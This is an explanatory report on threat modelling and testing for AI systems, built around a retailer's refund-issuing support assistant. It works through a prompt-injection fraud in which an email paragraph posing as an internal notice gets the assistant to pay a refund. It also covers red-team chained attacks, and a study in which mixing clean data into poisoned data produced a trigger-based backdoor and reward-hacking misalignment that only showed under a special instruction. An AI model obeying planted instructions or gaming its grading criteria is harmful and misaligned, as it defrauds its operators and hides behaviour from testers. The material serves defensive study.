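Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research in fields such as AI itself. But Anthropic does not commit to SL4 unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers hold back while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It plans to maintain at least its existing protections and to run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April 2026.

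The techniques and know-how behind models are also assets, but they are harder to list because no inventory of files will contain all of them. An employee can give them away in a conversation at a conference. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to these assets, identifying 44 attack vectors and defining five further levels. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be worth years of work.

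The retailer does not hold the model's weights, but it could still be harmed if someone stole them. A thief with a private copy of the model could test fraudulent emails on it until one worked, and neither the developer nor the retailer would see the failed attempts.

### Who answers for what

Responsibility for an AI system is usually split between three parties. The model developer trains the model, the application builder connects it to instructions, documents and tools, and the user organisation uses the resulting application. The retailer built its assistant on a model it bought, so it is both the application builder and the user organisation.

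The developer controls the training data, the weights and the release of new versions, but generally cannot see what a customer has connected the model to. The same incorrect sentence might be harmless in a program that writes poems but cost 200 euros in the retailer's program.

The builder controls the system prompt, documents, tools and credentials, but generally cannot see the training data. According to Kressel and colleagues, vendors do not describe that data well, and most organisations acquire large models with little or no means of determining their risks. The builder may also not know what an update has changed. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment of dangerous capabilities only when a new version is capable enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. A version below that threshold could still be more generous to angry customers than its predecessor, and only the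 retailer would have reason to check.

The user organisation controls accounts, permissions and business rules, and knows best what consequences a mistake would have. But if it bought a finished application, it might not see the system prompt or know which model the application uses.

Risks can go unaddressed when each of these parties expects another to handle them. A developer may expect builders to restrict their tools, while a builder relies on the model to refuse suspicious requests. To prevent this, the assessment should name one party responsible for each asset and record what evidence that party can provide. If the developer will not disclose where its training data came from, the assessment should list this as an unknown, because omitting it would make the system look safer than the evidence supports. Megas and colleagues also recommend checking a supplier's terms for data ownership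 and permitted uses before using its service.

### Stating the conditions of use

Khlaaf's operational design domain is meant to cover the circumstances in which harm could occur, which an asset list leaves out. It has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm arises), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets. Assessors take one intended use and work through the combinations. For a skin-cancer classifier, combining training data with race reveals the hazard that the program will miss cancers on skin tones that were rare in its training data. Khlaaf designed the method for hazard analysis, but stated conditions of use can set the scope of a security assessment just as well.

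For general-purpose models, Khlaaf proposes assessing each application separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This is hardly practical for the model's developer, whose customers may have thousands of uses that it never sees. Google DeepMind and Anthropic avoid the problem by setting thresholds for capabilities, such as serious help with a biological weapon, that apply whatever the customer's purpose. The resulting list is short enough to work through, but it covers only catastrophic harms, so someone else has to consider other harms, such as fraudulent refunds.

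The comparison with driving is also weaker in security, because a fraudster can deliberately send the assistant an email outside its domain, whereas no one directs rain at cars that cannot cope with it.

Agents that gain tools after approval are even harder to scope, and Khlaaf's proposal has no specific rule for them. Suppose the retailer approves the assistant and later lets it change delivery addresses. The stated use is still "orders and refunds", but a thief who deceives the assistant could now receive the parcel and have the purchase refunded as well. New risks can come from combinations of tools, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three tools form three pairs, and six tools form fifteen.

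The domain should therefore include the agent's tools and permissions, and adding a new one should suspend the approval until someone has assessed the addition. If an agent can find new tools by itself, a list of tool names will soon be out of date, so it is safer to define the domain by effects, such as how much money the agent can move and whose records it can read, and to issue credentials that permit nothing more.

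### Why checking the parts is not enough

Even a complete asset list can mislead if assessors check each item separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this with training data in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German, so the data looked harmless.

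They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it did not, so adding clean data had created a backdoor. Extra training did not explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

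Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data works by contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their simplified model, the share of the hidden trait that the trained copy shows is

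L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% after the addition of 100,000 clean ones.

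The team found the same pattern with harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for its work, with an instruction that its only goal was to pass a grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, against 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the set, the figure rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but was only 4.5% under an ordinary one, so a test without the special instruction would have missed the change.

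The experiments used two small language models, a simple image classifier and data constructed by the researchers, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial training. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. But a company that mixes purchased support conversations with its own could easily meet this condition. Its asset list should include the final mixture and the source of each part, and its testers should examine the model trained on that mixture.

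### The assistant's boundary and assets

The retailer's scope starts when a customer's email arrives and ends with the reply and any refund. It includes the mailbox, the program that assembles the model's input, the order database, the policy documents, the payment connection and the model's responses. It excludes the developer's servers and training process, but the retailer records its assumptions about them. It also excludes the warehouse's systems, except for the notes that the model reads.

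Under its stated conditions of use, the system handles emails about existing orders and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros to the original means of payment. Staff handle everything else.

| Asset | Main concern | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails and order records | Disclosure to strangers | Head of customer support |
| System prompt | Unauthorised changes to the refund rules | Application team |
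| Refund policy and warehouse notes | Planted instructions | Head of customer support |
| Credentials for mail, orders and payments | Theft or excessive permissions | IT security |
| Tools and the power to refund | Fraud; no limit yet on the monthly total | Head of finance |
| Model version | Unnoticed changes in behaviour | Application team, with notice from the developer |
| Training data and weights | Poisoning, theft | Developer; the retailer has only its statements |
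| Fine-tuning data | None in use; any future mixture needs a new assessment | Application team |

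## Identifying threats

Once the retailer has drawn the boundary and listed the assets, it can ask how someone might attack the system. The usual method is threat modelling. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes it through four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. Most of the work at this stage goes into answering the first two.

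### Drawing the data flows

The team answers the first question with a data flow diagram. As Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, explain, a basic diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the application), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. On the retailer's diagram, an email takes this route:

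1. The customer's email arrives in the mailbox.
2. A program combines the email with the system prompt, the refund policy and the order record, including any warehouse notes.
3. The program sends this text to the developer's model, which returns a reply and sometimes a request for a refund.
4. A second program checks the request and passes it to the payment service, using the assistant's credentials.
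5. The mail server sends the reply to the customer.

The team then marks the *trust boundaries*, the points where data passes from a less trusted source to a part of the system that can do more. Two are familiar from ordinary software: where the customer's email enters the mailbox, and where the refund request enters the payment service.

The assistant also has a boundary inside step 2, where the customer's words join the retailer's instructions in a single text. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), which describes how threat modelling has to change, treats the point where the prompt is assembled as a separate security boundary. It also advises teams to model the system as it operates, since design documents tend to simplify it.

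The team should write its assumptions beside the diagram. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) report in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that such assumptions usually remain implicit in practice. For example, the retailer may assume that only its own staff write warehouse notes. If staff copy customers' comments from return slips into those notes, the assumption is false, and an outsider has a second way to reach the model.

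### Asking what can go wrong

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, turns the second question into six more specific ones. Each type of threat violates one desirable property of a system, and *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* lists the pairs in the first two columns below. The examples are for the support assistant.

| Threat type | Property it violates | Example |
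|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A fraudster forges a customer's email address and asks about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Integrity | A warehouse worker adds a false note that goods have come back |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiability (nobody can credibly deny what they did) | The log shows a refund but not the email that led to it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's address |
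| Denial of service | Availability | Someone sends thousands of very long emails, and real complaints go unanswered |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer's text makes the assistant issue a refund that the policy forbids |

Asking all six questions about every element soon becomes laborious. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a company system with 46 elements, which would require 276 questions. STRIDE therefore links each kind of element to the threats most relevant to it. For example, it links data stores to information disclosure.

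This shortcut works less well for agents. *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. The retailer's model processes the email, holds order data in its input, passes some of that data to the customer and starts payments. If the team draws the model as a single process and asks only the questions for processes, it may miss threats that belong to the other three roles, so asking all six questions is safer.

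### From an email to a refund

Suppose a fraudster buys a jacket for 180 euros, keeps it, and emails a complaint about slow delivery. Further down, the email includes a paragraph written like an internal notice, stating that the warehouse has received the jacket and that the assistant should refund 180 euros.

The mail server accepts the email, which contains no malicious software. The assembly program copies it into the model's input. The model treats the paragraph as a notice from the retailer and requests a refund. The second program confirms that the amount is under 200 euros and that the money will go back to the original card. The payment service accepts the assistant's credentials and pays the refund.

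Every conventional check has worked. The failure occurs when the model gives a customer's words the same authority as the retailer's. This threat fits several STRIDE categories: the paragraph is disguised as a message from the retailer (spoofing), it alters the model's instructions (tampering), and it lets a customer use the retailer's power to pay (elevation of privilege). The choice of category matters little as long as the team records the threat once, with its route and effect.

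An *attack tree* records the route more precisely. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches are the conditions for reaching it, some of them alternatives and others all necessary. Written as a formula, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the tree for this fraud is:

unearned refund = own order ∧ (text in email ∨ text in warehouse note) ∧ model obeys ∧ nobody checks the return

This is more informative than a list entry that reads "prompt injection". It shows that the fraudster has to place an order first, which leaves a name and card number on record. It also shows that a perfect email filter would leave the route through the warehouse notes open, but a check against the record of returned goods would stop the fraud by either route.

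Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz produced a similar failure in their test chatbot. They scattered commands through an email that was otherwise an ordinary complaint, and the chatbot replied that it had made the sender an administrator and printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. But they describe no tool that would have let the chatbot change an account, so the reply shows that the model accepted the commands, not that anyone gained access. A threat model should distinguish these two outcomes. The consequences can be serious when a system has access to real files. Augment Code, a software vendor, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an injected prompt to extract internal files without any action by the user.

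### The assumptions that AI breaks

Microsoft attributes the difference between AI and ordinary software to three characteristics.

The first is nondeterminism. The assistant can answer the same email differently each time, so a threat model can show the route to a refund but not how often it works.

Microsoft also points to models' bias towards following instructions. Developers train models to be helpful and compliant, so a model may act on any text that reads like a request. Every flow into the prompt in the diagram could therefore carry commands, including those the team thinks of as reference material.

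The last is that the system grows as it gains tools and memory. If the retailer let the assistant keep notes about customers, a sentence an attacker planted in March could influence a refund in June. A diagram of how the system handles a single email would not show this connection, so the team would have to draw the memory as a data store and ask who can write to it.

Microsoft wants threat models to cover accidents as well as attacks. People may overestimate a system's abilities, use it for something its designers never intended, or accept wrong answers because the errors are hard to spot. At the retailer, a support worker might trust the assistant's inaccurate summary of a complaint and refuse a valid claim.

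Microsoft overstates some of the differences between securing AI systems and securing traditional software. It says traditional software treats untrusted input as data, but some programs fail to do this, which is why SQL injection exists. It also says traditional threat modelling assumes that teams can remove risks completely, but ordinary risk management has long included accepting residual risk.

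### Adapting STRIDE to AI

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents STRIDE-AI, a method that starts from the assets of a machine-learning project, such as raw data, labelled data and the trained model. The team uses failure mode and effects analysis to work out what each asset is supposed to do and how it could fail. It then identifies which security property each failure would damage, and uses that property to find the corresponding STRIDE type. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz later gave the name STRIDE-AI to a different framework.

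Mauri and Damiani also redefine the properties for machine learning. In ordinary software, a file is confidential if unauthorised people cannot read it. Training data can leak without anyone opening the file, because the model may reveal it. Their definition compares two models:

- F, trained on the data set f
- F′, trained on f − {e} + {r}, the same set with one entry e replaced by a random entry r

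The training set is confidential if, for every entry e, someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. If the retailer trained a model on customers' emails, nobody should be able to learn more about one email by querying the model than if that email had never been in the set. Some methods fail this test by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier answers by looking up the most similar training example, so anyone who has the classifier also has its training data.

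They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. An attacker could corrupt its training data by injecting false sensor readings or changing the labels on genuine ones. The devices that record the readings also sign them cryptographically, so an analyst can remove the branch for injected readings from the attack tree. The branch for changed labels must stay, because the company adds the labels after the devices sign the readings. A team that noted only that the data is signed could easily have dismissed both threats.

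This method suits organisations that train models. The retailer can use it for any fine-tuning data it collects, but the developer holds most of the other assets. The worked example also concerns a model that makes predictions from numbers, not an assistant that can mistake a complaint for an instruction.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz instead give each STRIDE type a new meaning for AI. The last column below shows what the retailer could miss by using only the new meanings.

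| STRIDE type | New meaning | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake service poses as a trusted model | A forged customer address |
| Tampering | Poisoning of data or the model | A false warehouse note |
| Repudiation | No way to trace an output to its source | A customer who denies having sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Recovery of training data by querying the model | An address taken from the order database |
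| Denial of service | Inputs that use up computing power | An ordinary failure of the mail server |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting round the model's trained restrictions | A stolen staff password |

The new meanings cover attacks that a conventional team might not know, but the old ones still apply, so the retailer should use both. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also tag certain points on the diagram as "probabilistic trust boundaries". For the assistant, the obvious candidate is the point where only the model's training and instructions stop a customer's text from acting as a command. Testers can use the tag to see where they have to measure how often the protection fails, because checking a setting would not be enough.

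*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six types and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, poisoning of the agent's context or memory, unsafe use of tools, and subversion of its reasoning. Teams can keep using the established checklist and are less likely to overlook these attacks. But A is defined by the kind of system an attack targets, while the original six types are defined by the property it violates, so the categories can overlap. The fraudulent refund, for example, fits both A and elevation of privilege, and two teams could report different totals for the same threats.

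### MAESTRO's layers and ATLAS's techniques

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* in 2025. The framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

| Layer | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The purchased model contains a backdoor |
| 2. Data operations | Someone plants instructions in the refund policy or an order record |
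| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library that runs the tools contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker takes over the server and its credentials |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Someone alters the logs to hide fraudulent refunds |
| 6. Security and compliance | A fraudster gets past an AI filter that screens emails |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | A customer manipulates the assistant into misusing its refund tool |

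The team divides its system into these layers and looks for threats within each one, then for threats that cross layers. Next, it assesses the risks, plans and implements mitigations, and monitors the result. Huang's lists also include agents whose goals diverge from their intended purpose, which can happen without an attacker.

The search across layers is the most distinctive step. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The user signs a "mandate", a digital authorisation that nobody can alter without detection. In the example, a user wants a camera for at most 50 dollars. An earlier software release has loosened the instructions for the component that checks proposed mandates against the user's request. A dishonest merchant then claims in its catalogue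 that the purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars, and its pricing tool returns a range of 50 to 80. The agent proposes a mandate with a limit of 80, the checking component does not flag it, and the user approves it. The merchant later charges 80. Every signature is valid because the manipulation took place before the user signed. The attack needed the loose instructions, the catalogue text and the tool result together.

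STRIDE can cover data poisoning, as Mauri and Damiani showed when they classified attacks on training data as tampering and spoofing. Huang later argued that STRIDE lacks the scope for such threats. A web developer who reads "tampering" may not think of training data, however. MAESTRO's more specific lists may help with this, but they take more work to use, and much of the retailer's extra work would be on layers that its suppliers control.

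Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors computer networks. They demonstrated two of the threats they identified in a prototype: replayed traffic that overloaded the agent, and false entries in the log that served as its memory. Each slowed the agent or increased its computing load. The prototype shows that the threats were real, but not that another method would have missed them. Their table assigns threats to layers called "perception", "reasoning" and "planning", which are not among Huang's seven, so even published work does not apply MAESTRO uniformly.

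The framework is changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains, so a threat recorded under "layer 5" is ambiguous unless the team notes the version.

MITRE ATLAS lists known attack techniques but doesn't provide a way to divide up the system. According to Mauri and Damiani, it draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and academic research. After finding the route from email to refund, the retailer can search ATLAS for prompt injection techniques, read how attackers have used them, and compare the suggested mitigations with its own. The retailer should note whether an entry is based on a real attack or a laboratory demonstration, because this will affect its estimate of likelihood.

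ATLAS does not include details specific to the retailer's system, such as the assistant's access to warehouse notes or its ability to pay out 200 euros. Mauri and Damiani criticise catalogues of this kind as static lists of attackers' actions, and argue for starting from a system's own assets. The two approaches work well in sequence. A team can first use its diagram to find where an attack would matter, then use the catalogue to find how an attacker could carry it out.

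### How much a threat model misses

Threat modelling misses threats even in ordinary software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 computer science master's students apply STRIDE, and measured how many valid threats they found per hour, how many of their threats were wrong and how many they overlooked. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the study concluded that STRIDE was relatively time-consuming and that its users tended to overlook threats. Experienced analysts might do better, but they are scarce. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) also describes this kind of analysis as requiring a lot of manual effort.

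Another problem is that two competent analysts can produce different lists from the same diagram without either making a mistake, because assumptions often go unrecorded. For example, one may trust the warehouse staff while the other does not.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods designed for AI. They searched the research literature, narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight, and selected three:

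- **AIaaS** (AI-as-a-Service) groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** organises attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram, and a software tool draws threats from ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

The researchers applied all three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of ten leading risks, one of which did not apply. AIaaS covered three of the other nine: data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive use of resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same three and prompt injection. AIaaS included evasion, but the researchers did not count this as prompt injection.

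None of the methods covered supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of outputs, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt or misinformation. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than it needs, would be the most worrying omission for the retailer because it includes the assistant's ability to pay refunds.

Seven of the company's developers then rated each method on seven dimensions, using a six-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every dimension. AIaaS scored higher than ADMIn for finding relevant threats, revealing ones the team would have missed, suggesting clear actions and fitting into existing work. One developer wrote about data leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

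All three methods scored lowest on socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and the system work together. The methods give the analyst datasets, models, inputs and data flows to examine, but nothing that represents a person who believes a wrong answer or has the job of checking it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend adding information about where a flawed output could travel, who has to validate it, and where too much trust in it would become dangerous. They suggest that AIaaS and ThreatFinderAI scored slightly better because both methods have the analyst consider who might carry out an attack.

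These ratings are weak evidence. There were only seven raters, all from one company, and they judged the methods from a written report without trying the methods themselves. The report also told them which OWASP risks each method had covered, so the agreement the researchers note between the low ratings and the gaps in coverage is not between two independent results.

### What the AP2 comparison measured

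In a larger comparison, Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2, then tested how many of them a STRIDE analysis would find. For the STRIDE analysis, they used STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write the threat model. They ran it once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol, which produced 124 threat scenarios.

A second language model compared each of the 48 threats in the catalogue with all 124 scenarios and judged 32 to be at least partly covered. The researchers checked these 32 judgements and downgraded one from full to partial, leaving 19 full matches, 13 partial matches and 16 threats with no match. Two outside specialists then reviewed the 16 unmatched threats and concluded that all were valid and none duplicated a matched threat.

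STRIDE-GPT missed only one of the nine threats in which someone acts under a false authority, a category close to spoofing in STRIDE. But it missed four of the ten that manipulate the meaning of a transaction, like the camera example, and four of the seven in which the records don't show who was responsible.

The overall figure of 67% may overstate the agreement between the two methods. As Aviv and colleagues acknowledge, both analyses used the same description of the payment process and the same security definitions, which could have led them towards the same threats. The matching rules were also generous, because the judge could combine several scenarios to cover one threat, and a match could count as partial even if it missed details specific to AP2. Full matches alone come to 40%. The models that wrote and judged the scenarios were different versions from the same developer, so they may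 also have described threats in similar ways.

Other features could have lowered the figure. The researchers did not check the 16 negative judgements for matches the judge missed, and further runs of STRIDE-GPT might have found more threats.

Even an accurate percentage would not show that MAESTRO finds more threats than STRIDE, because researchers who had studied the protocol closely built the MAESTRO list, while an automated tool produced the STRIDE list in five runs. The missing threats could be due to STRIDE, the tool or the difference in effort. The catalogue also can't be treated as a complete list of AP2's weaknesses, since both methods could have missed the same threat. All 124 scenarios matched something in the catalogue, which is mildly reassuring, but a broadly worded scenario will match something in most lists of 48 threats.

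### Language models as drafters

Threat modelling takes scarce expertise and a lot of time, which is an obvious reason to have a language model write the first draft. There is better evidence for doing this than for leaving the whole job to a model.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on a narrower task, classifying threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE type. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. Some outputs were not valid answers. Several of the models were small, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

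Grofsky (2025) reported better results with AegisShield, a tool that generates threat models from STRIDE and MITRE ATT&CK. ATT&CK is the older catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems that ATLAS complements. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies, and found the two sets similar in meaning. The tool also linked 85.4% of its threats to ATT&CK techniques. But with over 30 generated threats for every expert one, some close matches are to be expected, and neither similarity to an expert's threat nor a link to a known technique shows that a threat applies to the system.

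*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested models on the related task of threat intelligence, in which analysts study reports of real attacks. It found that models could greatly reduce the analysts' workload but still had significant difficulty matching attacks to ATT&CK techniques. AegisShield's 85.4% was for an easier task, because the tool attached techniques to threats it had just described in standard terms and did not have to recognise them in accounts of real attacks.

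ASTRIDE goes furthest towards automation. Three models that can read images examine a diagram of the system, and a fourth combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues describe the results as accurate but give little evidence for this. They trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams. They reported training statistics and examples of the output, but not how many threats the system missed or invented. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training; after training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. They also noted signs of overfitting, meaning that the models had partly learned the peculiarities of their training diagrams, and a real company's diagram may look quite different.

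None of these studies shows that a model can notice when the diagram is wrong. If the retailer's diagram omits the warehouse notes, a model working from it may miss them, but someone from the warehouse might notice. The team therefore needs people who know the business as well as technical staff, and the technical staff should include someone with a security background. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to leave the threat model to the people who built the assistant.

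The retailer's team should write its own list of threats before consulting a language model, so that the model's suggestions do not narrow its thinking. The team can then give the model the diagram and the asset list, run it several times, and look for threats the team missed. For each suggestion, someone should be able to trace the route from an attacker, across a marked boundary, to an asset. The team can set aside suggestions that fail this check and pass the others to the testers with the route written out.

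## Testing for vulnerabilities

The retailer's threat model lists routes an attacker might take, and testing shows which work. The software around the AI model, such as the mail server and the connection to the payment service, can go through the same tests as any other software. The AI model needs different tests, and passing them is weaker evidence of security.

### The ordinary cycle

Testers of ordinary software usually begin with a scanner, a program that compares installed software with a list of known flaws and tries common attacks. Scanners raise false alarms, so a tester confirms each finding by reproducing it. If the flaw is new, the tester reports it to the vendor, and an authorised organisation gives the flaw its own number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning or patch refers to. The vendor then writes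 a patch, users install it, and the tester repeats the attack to check that it fails.

This cycle is well established. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes most of it. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws between researchers and vendors. The US agencies CISA and NSA have issued similar advice on sorting reports, repairing flaws and assigning identifiers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

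The same cycle works for many flaws in AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of an AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach the service's internal resources. The engineers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network, without needing to change the model. Once a patch removes faulty code, the old attack fails every time, so the tester needs to repeat it only once or twice.

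### Attacking a model

Testers look for vulnerabilities in a language model by sending it attacks and observing the results, because the model has no faulty line of code to find. Automated probes are programs that send large numbers of attack prompts and score the replies. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT, for example, contains collections of prompts, ways of encoding them and multi-step attack strategies. In *red teaming*, people test a system by attacking it with permission. They often use such tools, but choose their goals and methods to suit the system. Testers also repeat each attack, because the model's replies vary.

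| Step | Ordinary software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A scanner looks for known flaws | Probes and red teams try many attacks |
| Confirm | A tester reproduces the flaw | Testers repeat the attack and record how often it works |
| Record | The flaw gets a CVE identifier | Often there is no public entry |
| Repair | The vendor corrects the code | The builder or developer makes the attack less likely to work |
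| Retest | The old attack fails | Testers measure the new success rate and try new attacks |

Khlaaf objected to calling this work red teaming. In cyber-security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Probing a model for harmful outputs tests only the model, and Khlaaf considered it closer to stress testing, in which engineers try extreme inputs to find unknown failures. Even a thorough test of the model would not show the retailer whether anyone in its finance department would notice 40 unusual refunds in one afternoon. To find that out, the retailer would have to stage the fraud without warning the finance staff.

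### Microsoft's lessons and later practice

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues published the team's lessons in January 2025.

They advise testers to start with the damage an attacker could do and work backwards to the ways of causing it. The retailer's testers would start with an unearned refund or a leaked address.

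Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Academic researchers have developed methods that calculate which changes to an input will push a model towards a chosen output. These methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which users of most commercial products do not have, and real attackers mostly write their prompts by hand.

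Many of the team's most effective attacks combined several weaknesses across a system. In one operation, the testers used prompts to discover a product's internal functions, planted an instruction that made the product write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, since the harm depended on the functions and data connected to the model.

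Bullwinkel and colleagues recommended using automated tools to cover more attacks and to estimate how often each failure occurs, but not to replace people. They found that language models could reliably score replies for simple properties such as hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cyber-security. They also recommended "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft had used on its Phi-3 models.

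These lessons come from the products of 2021 to 2024. The remark about scoring is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on how capable the scoring models were. The effort needed to find flaws has also changed. In July 2026, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue held a forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), participants reported that AI tools were producing many more findings in ordinary software, including false alarms, duplicates and flaws that did not exist. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that the difficulty was shifting from finding vulnerabilities to validating, coordinating and fixing them.

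Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that an AI tool could identify a real flaw and still recommend a weak repair. The forum dealt with flaws in code, which a tester can often confirm by running a short program. Testers who use AI to attack a model must also decide whether a reply counts as a failure.

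### Which AI flaws get a CVE identifier

Some prompt injection flaws fit the CVE system well. CIRCL, a Luxembourg centre that republishes CVE records, lists one in GitLab, a platform for developing software. The record gives the affected versions, including every release from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so a company that uses GitLab can check whether it needs to update. CERT/CC's list of notes includes a similar flaw in PandasAI that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code of their choice. It also includes flaws in how PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, loads saved data. All three products have version numbers, and their vendors can release corrected versions.

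Flaws in learned behaviour fit less well into the usual process of notifying a vendor and issuing a fix. In 2020, CERT/CC published a note about gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained this way can make it give wrong answers. The weakness comes from the method and affects products from many companies, so CERT/CC notified no particular vendor. It knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended training models on examples of attacks, which makes further attacks harder but does not guarantee safety, and protecting the model with other security measures.

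*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a CERT/CC note, describes a weakness shared by many chatbots. It lists seven vendors but includes a statement from only one, and it gives no CVE identifier.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE identifiers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not models. It sorts most of the identifiers proposed for models into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software around the model, and NVIDIA would assign the identifier to that software instead. Others concern tampered weights or poisoned data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain security. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as a tendency to memorise training data. NVIDIA does not consider this behaviour a vulnerability under the CVE definition and wants application designers to deal with it.

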